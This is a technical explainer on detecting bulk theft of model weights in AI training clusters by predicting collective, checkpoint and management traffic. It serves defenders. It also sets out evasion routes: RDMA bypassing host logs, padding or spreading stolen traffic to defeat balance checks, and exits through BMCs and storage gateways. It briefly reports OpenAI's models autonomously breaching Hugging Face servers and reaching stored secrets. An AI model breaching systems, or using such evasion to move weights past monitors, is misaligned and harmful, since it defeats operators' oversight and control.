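# Telling bulk theft of model weights apart from collective and checkpoint traffic in AI training clusters

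## Why a weight-sized transfer is not suspicious in a training cluster

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A company that trains a large model keeps them in a training cluster, which consists of hundreds or many thousands of servers connected by fast networks. Each server has several accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Anyone who copies the weights out of the cluster has the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of the boundary meant to contain it. Here, that boundary surrounds the systems that may hold weights and includes a known list of the links that cross it.

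Servers in a training cluster send one another amounts of data as large as the model, and sometimes the model itself, many times an hour throughout a run. A terabyte leaving one machine in a few minutes is therefore routine, though it would warrant investigation on an office network. Because size alone does not distinguish theft from normal traffic, the defender has to check where the data goes and whether the training job explains the transfer.

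### The weights, and what a thief gets

A model's size is its number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes per parameter and 1 TB at 1 byte. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a move from the 4- and 8-byte formats of scientific computing to 2-byte formats and increasingly to a 1-byte one, which saves time, memory bandwidth and power. A thief does not need the format that the training job uses, so if a 1-byte copy of this model runs well enough, the transfer to plan for is 1 TB.

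Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, listed the loss of expensive intellectual property first but considered other losses far worse. Whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training, and the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory, argues that for many providers the model is the entire product, and that a competitor with a copy can fine-tune it or serve it at negligible marginal cost. That cost is negligible only relative to the cost of training. A trillion-parameter model still needs a lot of hardware to run, which is one reason the best-funded thieves matter most.

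A news search in early December 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights over a network. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a theft may go unnoticed and a company that notices one may not disclose it. The nearest recent case was a different kind of break-in. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its infrastructure in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Secrets such as passwords and keys can help an attacker reach the weights, but copying the weights is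 a separate step that involves much more data.

### The networks of a cluster

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA GPUs, on which the company Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. Inside each server, eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link. The compute fabric, a high-speed network that uses InfiniBand in this cluster, connects GPUs in different servers. A storage network carries checkpoints and training data to and from file storage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state (extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter), and training can resume from it. Management traffic uses ordinary Ethernet. The operators keep the compute, storage and management networks physically separate so that none slows the others.

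The reference design for NVIDIA's own clusters is similar. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a compute fabric, a storage fabric and two management networks. The in-band network reaches the server's operating system. The out-of-band network reaches the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on the motherboard that works even when the operating system is not running. NVIDIA's architecture for its GB200 systems, however, puts storage and in-band management on one Ethernet fabric and divides them by segmentation rather than physical separation. On such a cluster, a switch configuration error can join two networks that look separate on the diagram.

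The table shows how long 2 TB would take to transfer over each network at full link speed, ignoring overheads. The first three speeds are those of Lablup's cluster, and the last comes from NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*.

| Network | What it carries | Link speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside a server | Exchanges among the server's eight GPUs | 0.9 TB/s each way per GPU | about 2 seconds |
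| Compute fabric | Exchanges among GPUs in different servers | 3.2 Tb/s per server | 5 seconds |
| Storage network | Checkpoints and training data | 200 Gb/s | 80 seconds |
| Out-of-band management | Power control, firmware updates, sensor readings | 1 Gb/s per port | about 4.4 hours |

A trillion-parameter model can cross one server's fabric ports in five seconds, and training requires servers to send that much data. Most fabric traffic comes from collectives, communication steps in which a group of accelerators exchange data. The best-known collective is all-reduce, which sums values across a group and gives every member the result. Training uses it to combine gradients, the corrections that each accelerator computes from its share of the data. Each parameter has one gradient value.

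Some training schemes send the weights themselves between servers. Upstage split its model into slices across groups of ten servers, with six such groups each holding a complete copy. At every training step, a server has to fetch the slices it lacks before it can compute with them. Theft therefore can't be recognised by content, because a packet in a legitimate exchange can hold exactly the same bytes as one sent to a thief.

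Checkpoints also create heavy storage traffic. In the main phase of Upstage's run, each of the sixty servers wrote about 20 GB roughly every two and a quarter hours, for a total of about 1.2 TB per checkpoint.

### From accelerator memory to the wire

In an ordinary network transfer, the operating system handles every packet. Red Hat's *Configuring InfiniBand and RDMA networks* describes the steps on the receiving machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, receives the data, determines which application should have it, wakes that application and waits for it to request the data. The application then copies the data from the kernel's memory into its own. These steps use processor time, and most security software operates at this stage.

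Remote direct memory access, or RDMA, takes the kernel out of the transfer. The network card reads and writes the application's memory directly. InfiniBand has RDMA built in, and RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) provides it on Ethernet. You, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RDNet*, break the process down as follows:

1. The application creates a queue pair on the card (a send queue and a receive queue, roughly the RDMA counterpart of a network socket), registers a region of memory for the card to use, and creates a queue for completion notices. These set-up calls involve the kernel's device driver.
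2. The two applications exchange the identifiers of their queues and memory regions, typically over an ordinary TCP/IP connection.
3. The sender posts a work request to its queue. This call runs entirely in the application's own space, without the kernel.
4. The card fetches the data from the registered memory and transmits it. The card at the far end writes it straight into memory there and returns an acknowledgement.
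5. The sender's card adds a completion notice to the queue, and the application collects it.

After set-up, an application can keep posting work requests until the connection closes. RDMA also has one-sided operations, which don't involve the processor at the other end. In a one-sided READ, a remote machine with the right identifiers can read data from a server's registered memory without any program on that server having to send it.

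The registered memory can belong to a GPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA gives the network card access to GPU memory, so weights can travel from the GPU across the server's internal bus to the card, then over the cable to the first switch, without having to enter the server's main memory. The switch is the first device on this route that can count the traffic and that an intruder in the server does not already control.

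The route to storage can be almost as direct. Without special support, data going from a GPU to a disk is copied twice because it passes through a "bounce buffer" in CPU memory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) describes how a transfer engine in the drive, network card or storage controller can skip this buffer and move data to or from GPU memory in a single copy. The CPU still prepares each transfer and specifies what to access, and the operating system takes part because the endpoint is a file system. The host can therefore log that a program wrote to a certain file, even though the data bypasses CPU memory.

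### What the host's own defences miss

Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) write in *RoCE BALBOA* that a transfer that bypasses the operating system also bypasses every security feature and access control in it. A host firewall can't filter these packets because the kernel doesn't process them. The current version of RoCE uses ordinary UDP packets addressed to port 4791, so a router could filter on that port number, but the same rule in the server's own kernel would have no effect. Operating-system logs also miss these transfers, because posting a work request involves no call into the kernel. An endpoint agent (a security program that watches a server's processes, files and connections) may record that a process started and opened a TCP connection, but not how much data the process moved by RDMA or to whom.

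In a test by You et al., a hostile client issued RDMA connection requests in quick succession and never completed the exchange. After 1,017 connections the server could accept no more, and the flood was invisible to the kernels on both machines. The test exhausted a server's resources rather than stealing data, but theft over RDMA would be just as invisible to the kernels.

An operator can recover some of this visibility, with some loss of performance. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.1 (2025 LTS U1)* (2025) says that the standard capture tool tcpdump can record kernel-bypassing traffic if run on the RDMA device, but that this can slow the traffic. Operators are therefore unlikely to leave it on throughout a training run. The system that You and colleagues built traces the RDMA calls themselves, including data sizes and remote addresses, and blocks unauthorised ones, with less than 5% overhead.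 Tracing through the kernel would add 2 to 4 microseconds to each call, which is a large delay for transfers that finish in a few microseconds.

Their design assumes, however, that the host's kernel is trustworthy and that applications use the standard RDMA library. Those assumptions are reasonable if an intruder is confined to one container (an isolated package of software on a shared server), but not if the intruder has administrator rights on the machine. Heer and colleagues move encryption and packet inspection into the network card, out of the operating system's reach. Their prototype runs at 100 Gb/s, a quarter of the speed of a single fabric port on Lablup's servers, which have eight such ports each. Host tools are useful, but a defender who is worried about weight theft should not depend on them to detect it.

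### Where data can leave

Border routers, which connect the cluster to the company's wider network and the internet, are the obvious exit for stolen weights. If the site also serves users, model responses go out through these routers, and those responses can carry weights too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines this possibility for a 1 TB model. At the traffic it assumes, an attacker could send out a copy in about a day, and the paper's checks on the output would lengthen that to more than 200 days.

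Storage has its own gateways. Guo and Tomlinson describe data transfer nodes, which move large datasets between external storage and the fast storage inside, and note that high-security sites can limit the transfer rate at these nodes. They also point out that a storage system may share models with outside parties. An authorised checkpoint can sit in storage for weeks and then leave through such a gateway without involving an accelerator or causing unusual traffic on the compute fabric.

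Management interfaces are fast enough to matter, even at 1 Gb/s per port. The out-of-band switch in NVIDIA's parts list has 48 of those ports and four 100 Gb/s uplinks, so with every port busy, 2 TB would pass through it in under six minutes. The BMCs on this network run independently of the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found ways to take full remote control of them and then move into the host.

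Links to other sites are a harder case. Developers now train single models across several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fibre so that they can work together in near real time. Such links carry large volumes of training traffic over cable that runs for long distances outside any fenced site.

Traffic monitors cannot detect weights that are physically carried out on removable media, such as a drive pulled from a server for repair, or on a laptop, because the data never crosses the network boundary. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, though this was becoming less common. Preventing this kind of theft requires searches, encrypted disks and an inventory of drives.

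### Two different questions

Large transfers are normal inside the fabric, so the defender checks whether the right servers are exchanging the right amounts of data at the right times for the job. The defender predicts the legitimate traffic from the job's configuration and the record of authorised transfers, then subtracts this prediction from the traffic the network carried to get the residual. Even a small percentage error in the prediction can hide a theft. If a server sends 100 GB/s and the prediction is accurate to within 1%, up to 1 GB/s can go unexplained, which is enough to move 2 TB in 33 minutes.

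At an exit, defenders have to decide whether the data should be leaving at all. Lablup's monitoring system collected about 126 GB of raw measurements from the 63 servers over 55 days, or 2.3 GB a day. If an exit carried only that stream, a 2 TB copy of a model would equal more than two years of normal traffic. One server's fabric ports can move the same 2 TB in five seconds. A simple detector would notice the copy at the exit, provided that someone is measuring traffic on that link and the thief sends the data quickly.

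Some real exits are busier. A public inference service sends data out all day, and a storage gateway may copy whole datasets on a schedule, so the defender needs a list of approved transfers to compare against. When a link connects two training sites, the defender must decide whether both are inside the boundary. If they are, the link is part of the fabric, and the defender has to predict its traffic like the rest. If the far site is outside, the link is an exit that carries weight-sized transfers by design, so an alarm based on transfer size loses most of its value there.

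Monitoring the fabric can still help detect theft. Weights in accelerator memory have to reach a machine with an external connection before they can leave the network. A stream of data from a training server to a machine that isn't part of the job is unusual at any volume, and monitoring may detect it before any weights have left.

### What the standards assume

Most security standards emphasise controls at the network's exits and at inspection points inside it, and the inspection points cause problems in a training cluster. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examines where the assumptions behind the most widely used standards fail in a data centre that has a single owner and trains frontier models. These standards include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, ISO/IEC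 27001 and SOC 2. The report's main finding is that none of them was designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply.

The most important failure here is that conventional designs concentrate on "north-south" traffic, into and out of the data centre, and divide the interior into segments with inspection between them, while a training cluster's traffic is overwhelmingly "east-west", from server to server. FAI concludes that this volume of internal traffic makes segmentation and inline inspection less useful, and that accelerator fabrics lack the inspection and enforcement points that standards rely on. It also concludes that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate IT may be infeasible at these speeds. Checkpoints are both the recovery mechanism for a long run and a portable copy of the model, and FAI notes that existing standards don't cover them well enough.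 There is also no shared vocabulary for events such as weight exfiltration. Operators therefore have to either treat the cluster as a conventional data centre or improvise.

FAI proposes starting from NIST's high-impact set of controls and documenting, for each fabric, where a missing control needs a substitute. In the meantime, it recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, isolate the management networks and protect them most strictly, and prepare response plans for weight theft.

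FAI analysed documents and did not measure traffic on a working cluster, so "may be infeasible" is a judgement about throughput. That judgement is sound for tools that must read every packet, because each server in Lablup's cluster can send 400 GB every second. It applies much less to counting, since a switch can total the bytes through each port without looking inside them. The NIST draft that followed in July 2026 similarly says that the scale and speed of these sites pose "tremendous challenges" for monitoring and real-time anomaly detection. Guo and Tomlinson nonetheless recommend watching the patterns of communication between processes inside the cluster, but they do not explain how an operator would know which patterns are normal.

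## Predicting the traffic of all-reduce and other collectives

A training job's traffic can mostly be predicted by arithmetic, because engineers decide before the run how to divide the model and the data among the GPUs. That division largely determines what each GPU sends, and to which others, at every step (one update of the weights). The same pairs of machines repeatedly exchange similar volumes of data. In *Routing for Large ML Models*, Cohen, Yallouz and colleagues (2025) propose using this regularity to choose network routes before the data starts to flow.

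### What each kind of parallelism sends

Large jobs combine several ways of dividing the work. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, calculates the traffic from the three most common ones for a small model of about 128 million parameters on eight GPUs.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different data. Once per step, the copies combine their gradients by all-reduce so they all make the same update. At 2 bytes per gradient, the gradients take up 256 MB here. A GPU's partners are the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other copies.

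Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages of consecutive layers. A GPU sends its activations (intermediate results) to the GPU with the next stage, which later returns gradients of the same size. The volume depends on how much text the GPUs are processing rather than on the number of parameters. In the small example, the GPUs transfer 50 MB in each direction per batch. Real systems split the batch into micro-batches, which makes the transfers smaller and more frequent but leaves the total unchanged.

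Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. The GPUs in a tensor group must combine partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, they run a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Only very fast links can keep up, so engineers usually keep a tensor group inside one server, where the traffic travels over NVLink and doesn't cross the compute fabric's switches.

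Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate network picks one or a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its tokens to the chosen experts through one all-to-all exchange, a collective in which every member can send different data to every other member, and gets the results back through a second.

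### Counting the bytes in a ring all-reduce

For large messages, all-reduce usually arranges the members of a group in a ring. Suppose there are d members and each holds N values to be summed.

1. Every member cuts its N values into d equal chunks.
2. In each of d − 1 rounds, every member sends one chunk to the next member in the ring and adds the chunk arriving from the previous member to its own values. At the end, each member holds the complete sum for one chunk. This half of the operation is also a collective in its own right, the reduce-scatter.
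3. In another d − 1 rounds, the finished chunks travel around the ring until every member has all of them. This half is the all-gather.

Each member has then sent 2(d − 1) chunks of N/d values:

**bytes sent per member = N × bytes per value × 2(d − 1)/d**

With four members the last factor is 1.5, and in large groups it approaches 2. Each member receives exactly as much as it sends, though it sends to one neighbour and receives from the other. Cohen and colleagues use the example of Bloom, a model about the size of GPT-3. In a ring of eight servers, each server sends 14 chunks of more than 15 gigabits each, which together take over two seconds on a 100 Gb/s link.

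### A 405-billion-parameter case

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a real configuration for the formula. Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, with tensor groups of 8, 16 pipeline stages and 128 data-parallel copies. Each copy of the model therefore occupies 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and each GPU holds about 3.16 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the gradients on one GPU take up 6.33 GB. Each GPU sends 2 × 127/128 times that amount per step, or about 12.6 GB, which comes to about 206 TB across the cluster. All of this traffic crosses the fabric, because each tensor group fills a server and the other copies are in other servers.

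The weights, at 2 bytes each, come to 0.81 TB, so one stolen copy would add about 0.4% to the gradient traffic of a single step. A step takes about six seconds, given the 400 trillion operations per second per GPU that Meta reports and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. An hour of training puts roughly 119,000 TB of gradients on the fabric, and the stolen copy would be 0.0007% of that. No realistic prediction of the cluster's total traffic is accurate enough to reveal it.

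Theft is easier to detect when traffic is counted in smaller units. If the whole copy left through one GPU's network port, it would equal 64 steps of that port's gradient traffic and take 16 seconds even at a full 400 Gb/s. If each of the 128 GPUs that together hold a copy sent out its own part, each would send an extra 6.3 GB, or 50% of its normal traffic for a step. The excess falls back to 0.4% per port only if the copy is spread evenly over all 16,384 GPUs. A defender should therefore predict each port's traffic for each step and use the cluster total as a rough check on the model of the job.

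### Which formula applies

The method used to combine gradients changes the amount of traffic by far more than a theft would. Unlike the worked case, Meta's actual run summed gradients in 4-byte numbers for numerical stability and used fully sharded data parallelism, in which GPUs store slices of the weights and fetch the rest, much as Upstage's servers did. The GPUs fetch the weights with an all-gather and later distribute the summed gradients with a reduce-scatter. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes a form in which GPUs gather the weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Meta saved one gather by keeping the gathered weights in memory between the two passes.

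All-reduce can also use a tree, in which members add up values on the way to a root and the result travels back down. Avesani and colleagues show that the group sends the same total as in a ring, but individual members send different amounts. A leaf sends its values once, and a member with two children sends three times as much. A library can even this out by running two trees with the roles swapped. Trees suit small messages, while rings suit large ones. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, automatically selects one based on message size and hardware, according to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), so the same training code can produce different flows on different clusters.

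The switches can also add up the gradients. With in-network reduction, which NVIDIA sells for its InfiniBand switches as SHARP, each GPU sends its gradients to the switches once and gets the sum back once. Each GPU therefore sends N values instead of nearly 2N, and it sends them to a switch instead of to another GPU. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of such designs, explains that arithmetic units in the switch chips add the values as fast as the packets arrive. NVLink switches can do the same inside a server, as *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) describes, but that traffic doesn't reach the fabric.

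The table applies these variants to the worked case.

| How the job combines gradients | Sent by each GPU per step |
|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce, 2-byte gradients | 12.6 GB |
| Ring all-reduce, 4-byte gradients | 25.1 GB |
| Fully sharded, 4-byte gradients, 2-byte weights gathered once | 18.8 GB |
| Simple binary tree, 2-byte gradients | 6.3 GB at a leaf, 19.0 GB at a member with two children |
| In-network reduction, 2-byte gradients | 6.3 GB |

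A defender who assumes ring all-reduce when the switches are doing the reduction overestimates the cluster's traffic by about 102 TB per step, enough room for 125 copies of the weights. On older switches, this error can change with what else is running, because the second generation of SHARP provides in-network reduction to only one large job at a time. The third generation serves several.

Two smaller effects also matter at this precision. *ZipCCL* compresses collectives without loss, so the number of bytes sent depends on the values in the data, and the formula gives only an approximate upper limit. Packet headers also add bytes that the formula leaves out, though these are easy to calculate. A RoCE packet with 4,096 bytes of data carries roughly 60 bytes of headers and checksums, which adds about 1.5%, nearly four times a stolen copy's share of the traffic.

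Recording what the library did is safer than guessing. NVIDIA ships a plugin for NCCL, called Inspector, that logs the type, size and group of collectives while a job runs. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for analysing these logs and reports a measured overhead below 2%. When a 340-billion-parameter model was training on 2,048 GPUs, a few combinations of group and message size made up the vast majority of calls. The main data-parallel groups, for instance, had 32 members and exchanged messages of 13 to 27 MB. Inspector samples collectives, so its logs show which formula applies but don't give a full count. The logs also come from the host, where an intruder with administrator rights could alter them. A theft that bypasses NCCL would still add bytes at the switch that match no log entry.

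### Prediction against measurement

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests such predictions most directly. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in two configurations, one with four pipeline stages and tensor groups of four, the other with two pipeline stages and tensor groups of eight. For each configuration, they drew a heatmap of the traffic between every pair of GPUs. Tensor and data-parallel groups appear as regular blocks, and pipeline traffic appears as two diagonal lines. Many pairs exchanged no traffic. The two heatmaps differ, and the paper shows that one can draw such a map from the configuration alone.

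They then compared predicted and measured volumes for three models of 39 to 145 billion parameters and found close agreement. Tensor traffic made up more than 99% of the bytes, and their formulas show why. Each tensor all-reduce covers 2 × b × s × h bytes, where b is the number of sequences in a micro-batch, s is their length in tokens and h is the number of values that represent a token. A job that recomputes activations to save memory runs six of these all-reduces per layer for each micro-batch. In one of their 39-billion-parameter set-ups, each GPU sends about 8.5 GB of tensor traffic for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, while the gradient all-reduce takes 4.9 GB for the entire step.

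That share can vary between jobs, though. Most of the runs had only two data-parallel copies. Li and colleagues argue that larger runs would look much the same, but the ring factor rises from 1 to nearly 2 as copies are added, and each copy often processes less text. When Meta went from 64 copies to 128, the sequences per copy fell from 32 to 16. Jia and colleagues found almost the reverse split, with 70% of the recorded bytes passing between servers and 30% staying on NVLink. Sampling may explain part of the difference, and the jobs also differed. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for a monitor on the fabric, which doesn't count tensor traffic that stays inside a server. The defender should still calculate the split for the specific job.

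The timing of the traffic is also regular. Li and colleagues recorded one GPU during the training of the 145-billion-parameter model and saw bursts of transmission alternate with silence while the GPU computed. A step with m micro-batches produces 2m blocks of transfers, m forward and m backward, each with several tensor transfers and one pipeline transfer. In *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024) trained a small image model and found that traffic in the busiest 5 milliseconds ran at more than 60 times the average rate.

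The time a collective takes is harder to predict precisely than the number of bytes it moves. Li and colleagues' formulas predicted times within about 5% of those measured for most ordinary models. Jia and colleagues ran the same collectives in isolation and in real training, and found that the average speed was the same but speeds varied two to five times as much in training. A slow collective still moves the same number of bytes, so bytes per step is a steadier baseline than bytes per second.

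### Why mixture-of-experts traffic is only partly predictable

In a mixture-of-experts model, the gate network chooses experts based on the input text, so nobody can calculate in advance how much data one GPU will send another. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a production data centre where 128 GPUs were training Mixtral 8×7B. The load on each expert changed from one step to the next, and a few pairs of GPUs carried most of the all-to-all traffic. Expert traffic made up about 30% of the total for that model, and more than 80% for two models whose experts each fitted on a single GPU. A formula therefore cannot predict a large part of the traffic volume.

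Several features of expert traffic are still predictable. Liao and colleagues found that it stays within a pipeline stage, because only the GPUs that share a layer exchange its tokens. The set of GPUs that can exchange this traffic is therefore fixed, even though the amounts vary. Li and colleagues found that each layer makes four all-to-all exchanges per batch and that the first determines the other three, because results return along the paths that the tokens took and the backward pass repeats the pattern. During the first 500 training steps of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the traffic also became more even as the gate learned to spread the load. The average volume rose over the same period because the gate could send each token to one or two experts and increasingly sent it to two, so a baseline from the first hour would have been too low later on.

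Engineers can make expert traffic steadier. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes penalties that discourage the gate from overloading a few experts, a limit beyond which the system drops tokens, and fixed-size inputs for every expert. If the inputs have a fixed size and the padding is also sent over the network, expert traffic becomes about as predictable as the rest of the collective traffic. But training engineers choose these settings for speed and model quality, and are unlikely to change them to make monitoring easier.

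### What an extra copy would disturb

The predicted set of partners for each GPU is the strongest evidence, because it stays correct despite almost any error in the predicted volume. In the 405-billion-parameter case, a GPU has 127 data-parallel partners and two or three others in neighbouring or linked pipeline stages. The job therefore requires it to send bulk data to fewer than 1% of the 16,376 GPUs outside its own server. Jia and colleagues saw collectives that involved every GPU in the job, but these carried only very small coordination messages. The job does not explain gigabytes sent to any other machine, and an intruder can route stolen weights through legitimate partners for only part of the way out of the cluster.

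Sent and received bytes should also balance. They do in a ring, in a tree and with in-network reduction, and pipeline neighbours return as much as they get. Expert traffic also balances for each pair over a layer if tokens and results use the same number format. A stream of stolen weights goes one way and leaves a surplus at the sender. Balance is worth checking mainly because it takes little effort and needs no formula, but the check has gaps. A machine that relays the weights receives as much as it sends, and an intruder could send junk data in the return direction to hide the surplus.

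The defender can also compare GPUs across copies of the model. In a ring all-reduce, all 128 GPUs that hold the same part of the model should send the same number of bytes in each step. If one sends 6 GB more than the others, the defender can see the difference without knowing whether each gradient value takes 2 bytes or 4. The comparison fails if the intruder controls all 128 GPUs and spreads the theft evenly among them.

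Timing can also help identify traffic that isn't from a collective, if measurements are fine enough, because bulk data that leaves a GPU while the job is computing doesn't belong to any collective. But the gaps between collectives last milliseconds, far less than the usual interval between readings of a switch counter, and some jobs deliberately fill them by sending gradients during the backward pass.

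### What blurs the prediction

Large jobs are often interrupted. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day, of which 47 were planned. If a restart brings in replacement servers, the pairs of servers that communicate change, and a prediction based on the old pairs would flag the new servers as unexpected. The prediction therefore has to use the scheduler's current list of machines.

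Smaller faults move a job's traffic without stopping the job. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), from a company that runs training clusters, describes backup connections that take over when a port on a network card fails, which it says is frequent. *R2CC* (2025) reports a similar system that keeps up to 93% of normal throughput during such failures. If traffic moves to another card in the same server, one port carries nothing and another carries more than predicted, but the server's total stays the same. Adding up each server's ports before comparing them with the prediction removes most of the false alarms this causes.

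Slow links can change which GPUs exchange data during a run. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion. The library it describes measures the speed of each path during training, works out a new pattern of transfers around the slow ones and switches to it in about 12 milliseconds. A GPU using such a library can therefore legitimately gain a new neighbour mid-run. The new neighbour still belongs to the same group, so a map that allows traffic between all members of a group is more reliable than one that lists only the current ring.

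Retries look like theft because the sending card transmits lost packets again, which raises the sender's count above the receiver's. Network cards count retransmissions separately, and the defender needs to check that number before treating a surplus as stolen data.

Planned changes have larger effects, but operators know about them in advance. Meta began with 8,192 GPUs and 64 copies of the model, moved to 16,384 GPUs and 128 copies, and then trained on sequences sixteen times as long with only eight copies. For that last stage it added context parallelism, which divides a long text among GPUs and makes them gather parts of one another's attention data. Each change requires recalculating the expected traffic from a trustworthy record of the configuration, because an intruder who can edit that record can enter a false change beforehand to explain the traffic from a theft.

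When several jobs run on one cluster, their traffic adds up on shared links. Even the flows within a single job compete for links, but they do so in patterns that repeat. Long, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, analysed a trace from 256 GPUs in which flows competed for links 65,870 times, and found only 1,488 distinct patterns. They expect far less repetition in public clouds, where unrelated customers come and go. A developer that runs its own cluster knows every job and can add up their predicted traffic, but a cloud operator may first have to infer each customer's job from flow records. In both cases, traffic is easier to predict at the ports where servers join the fabric than on the links between switches, because a large training job usually has whole servers to itself.

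## Predicting checkpoint writes and restart reads

Checkpoints cross the storage network far less often than gradients cross the compute fabric, but each one contains the whole model. The weights in accelerator memory are split across many servers, whereas a thief who reaches the checkpoint store finds them already assembled, along with copies from earlier in the run. The defender has to predict both the writes to the store that save a checkpoint and the reads from it that load one when a job starts or restarts.

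### What a checkpoint holds

A job can't resume training from the weights alone. Most large models train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. The software usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because rounding to 2 bytes would erase tiny updates. These three values take 4 bytes each, so with the 2-byte weights, a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, seven times the size of the weights alone. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) uses this figure to size storage, though Lockwood's technical notes elsewhere suggest 16 bytes.

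*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer state in the checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model. The weights were in 140 files and the optimizer state in eight others, so a thief can take only the weight files. An alarm set to trigger on a checkpoint-sized read would miss this theft, which is only about one-seventh as large.

MLPerf Storage, a benchmark for storage systems, includes checkpoints for four model sizes. The sizes in the second column below come from Wilson and De Salvador's *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre*.

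| Parameters | Checkpoint | Weights at 2 bytes | Checkpoint ÷ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 105 GB | 16 GB | 6.6 |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 140 GB | 6.5 |
| 405 billion | 5.29 TB | 0.81 TB | 6.5 |
| 1 trillion | 18 TB | 2 TB | 9.0 |

The first three come to about 13 bytes per parameter, or 14 if the benchmark counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger. The last is less certain because MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, gave 15 TB for the trillion-parameter checkpoint in its own description, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state. These differences matter because an error of 1 byte per parameter is as large as a complete copy of the weights in a 1-byte format. The operator should measure the job's own checkpoints rather than rely on a rule of thumb.

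The number of GPUs has little effect on the total. Data-parallel copies of the model are identical, so the job needs to save only one.

### How a save appears on the network

In a synchronous save, training stops until the checkpoint is safely stored. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya et al., 2026) describes the default method in PyTorch, a widely used training framework. The program copies the data from the GPUs into main memory, converts it to a stream of bytes and writes it to storage, one step after another. The compute fabric goes quiet while the storage network carries a short, intense burst. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators should save every 9.3 minutes and stop for no more than 28 seconds each time. With 100,000 accelerators, the save has to finish in 4.4 seconds, so a 15 TB checkpoint would need more than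 3 TB/s.

Few storage systems can accept data that fast, and large jobs commonly save asynchronously instead. Gossman and colleagues break the process into four stages:

1. The program separates the large arrays of numbers from the small remaining objects, such as settings and random-number seeds, and converts the small objects to bytes. Training pauses for this.
2. It copies the arrays from GPU memory to main memory. Some software pauses training here too. The system that Maurya and colleagues built copies them while the GPUs compute, which is safe because the weights don't change until the end of a step.
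3. It writes everything to storage in the background while training continues.
4. It adds a header that gives the position of each array in the file.

An asynchronous save sends the same number of bytes to storage as a synchronous one, but over a longer time and alongside the job's collectives. A defender therefore can't expect collective traffic to pause during a save, and a burst of storage writes in the middle of a training step is normal.

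Some systems save checkpoints at several levels. Lockwood's notes describe Microsoft's Nebula, which copies a checkpoint to main memory, then to a neighbouring server's solid-state drive, and finally to shared storage. The copy to the neighbour is a large transfer between servers that isn't part of any collective, so the defender has to add it to the map of expected partners. It also leaves weights on drives outside the main store, where the store's counters can't register a later read.

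### 523 checkpoints on one cluster

Lablup's study of the 504-GPU cluster shows how regular this traffic can be. Over 55 days, the analysts detected 523 checkpoints as spikes in writes to storage over NFS (Network File System), a protocol that lets a server use remote storage much like a local disk. Each checkpoint was about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes for each of the model's 102 billion parameters. This is slightly more than the 1,200 GB that sixty training servers would write at an average of 20 GB each, probably because that average also counts the cluster's three spare servers.

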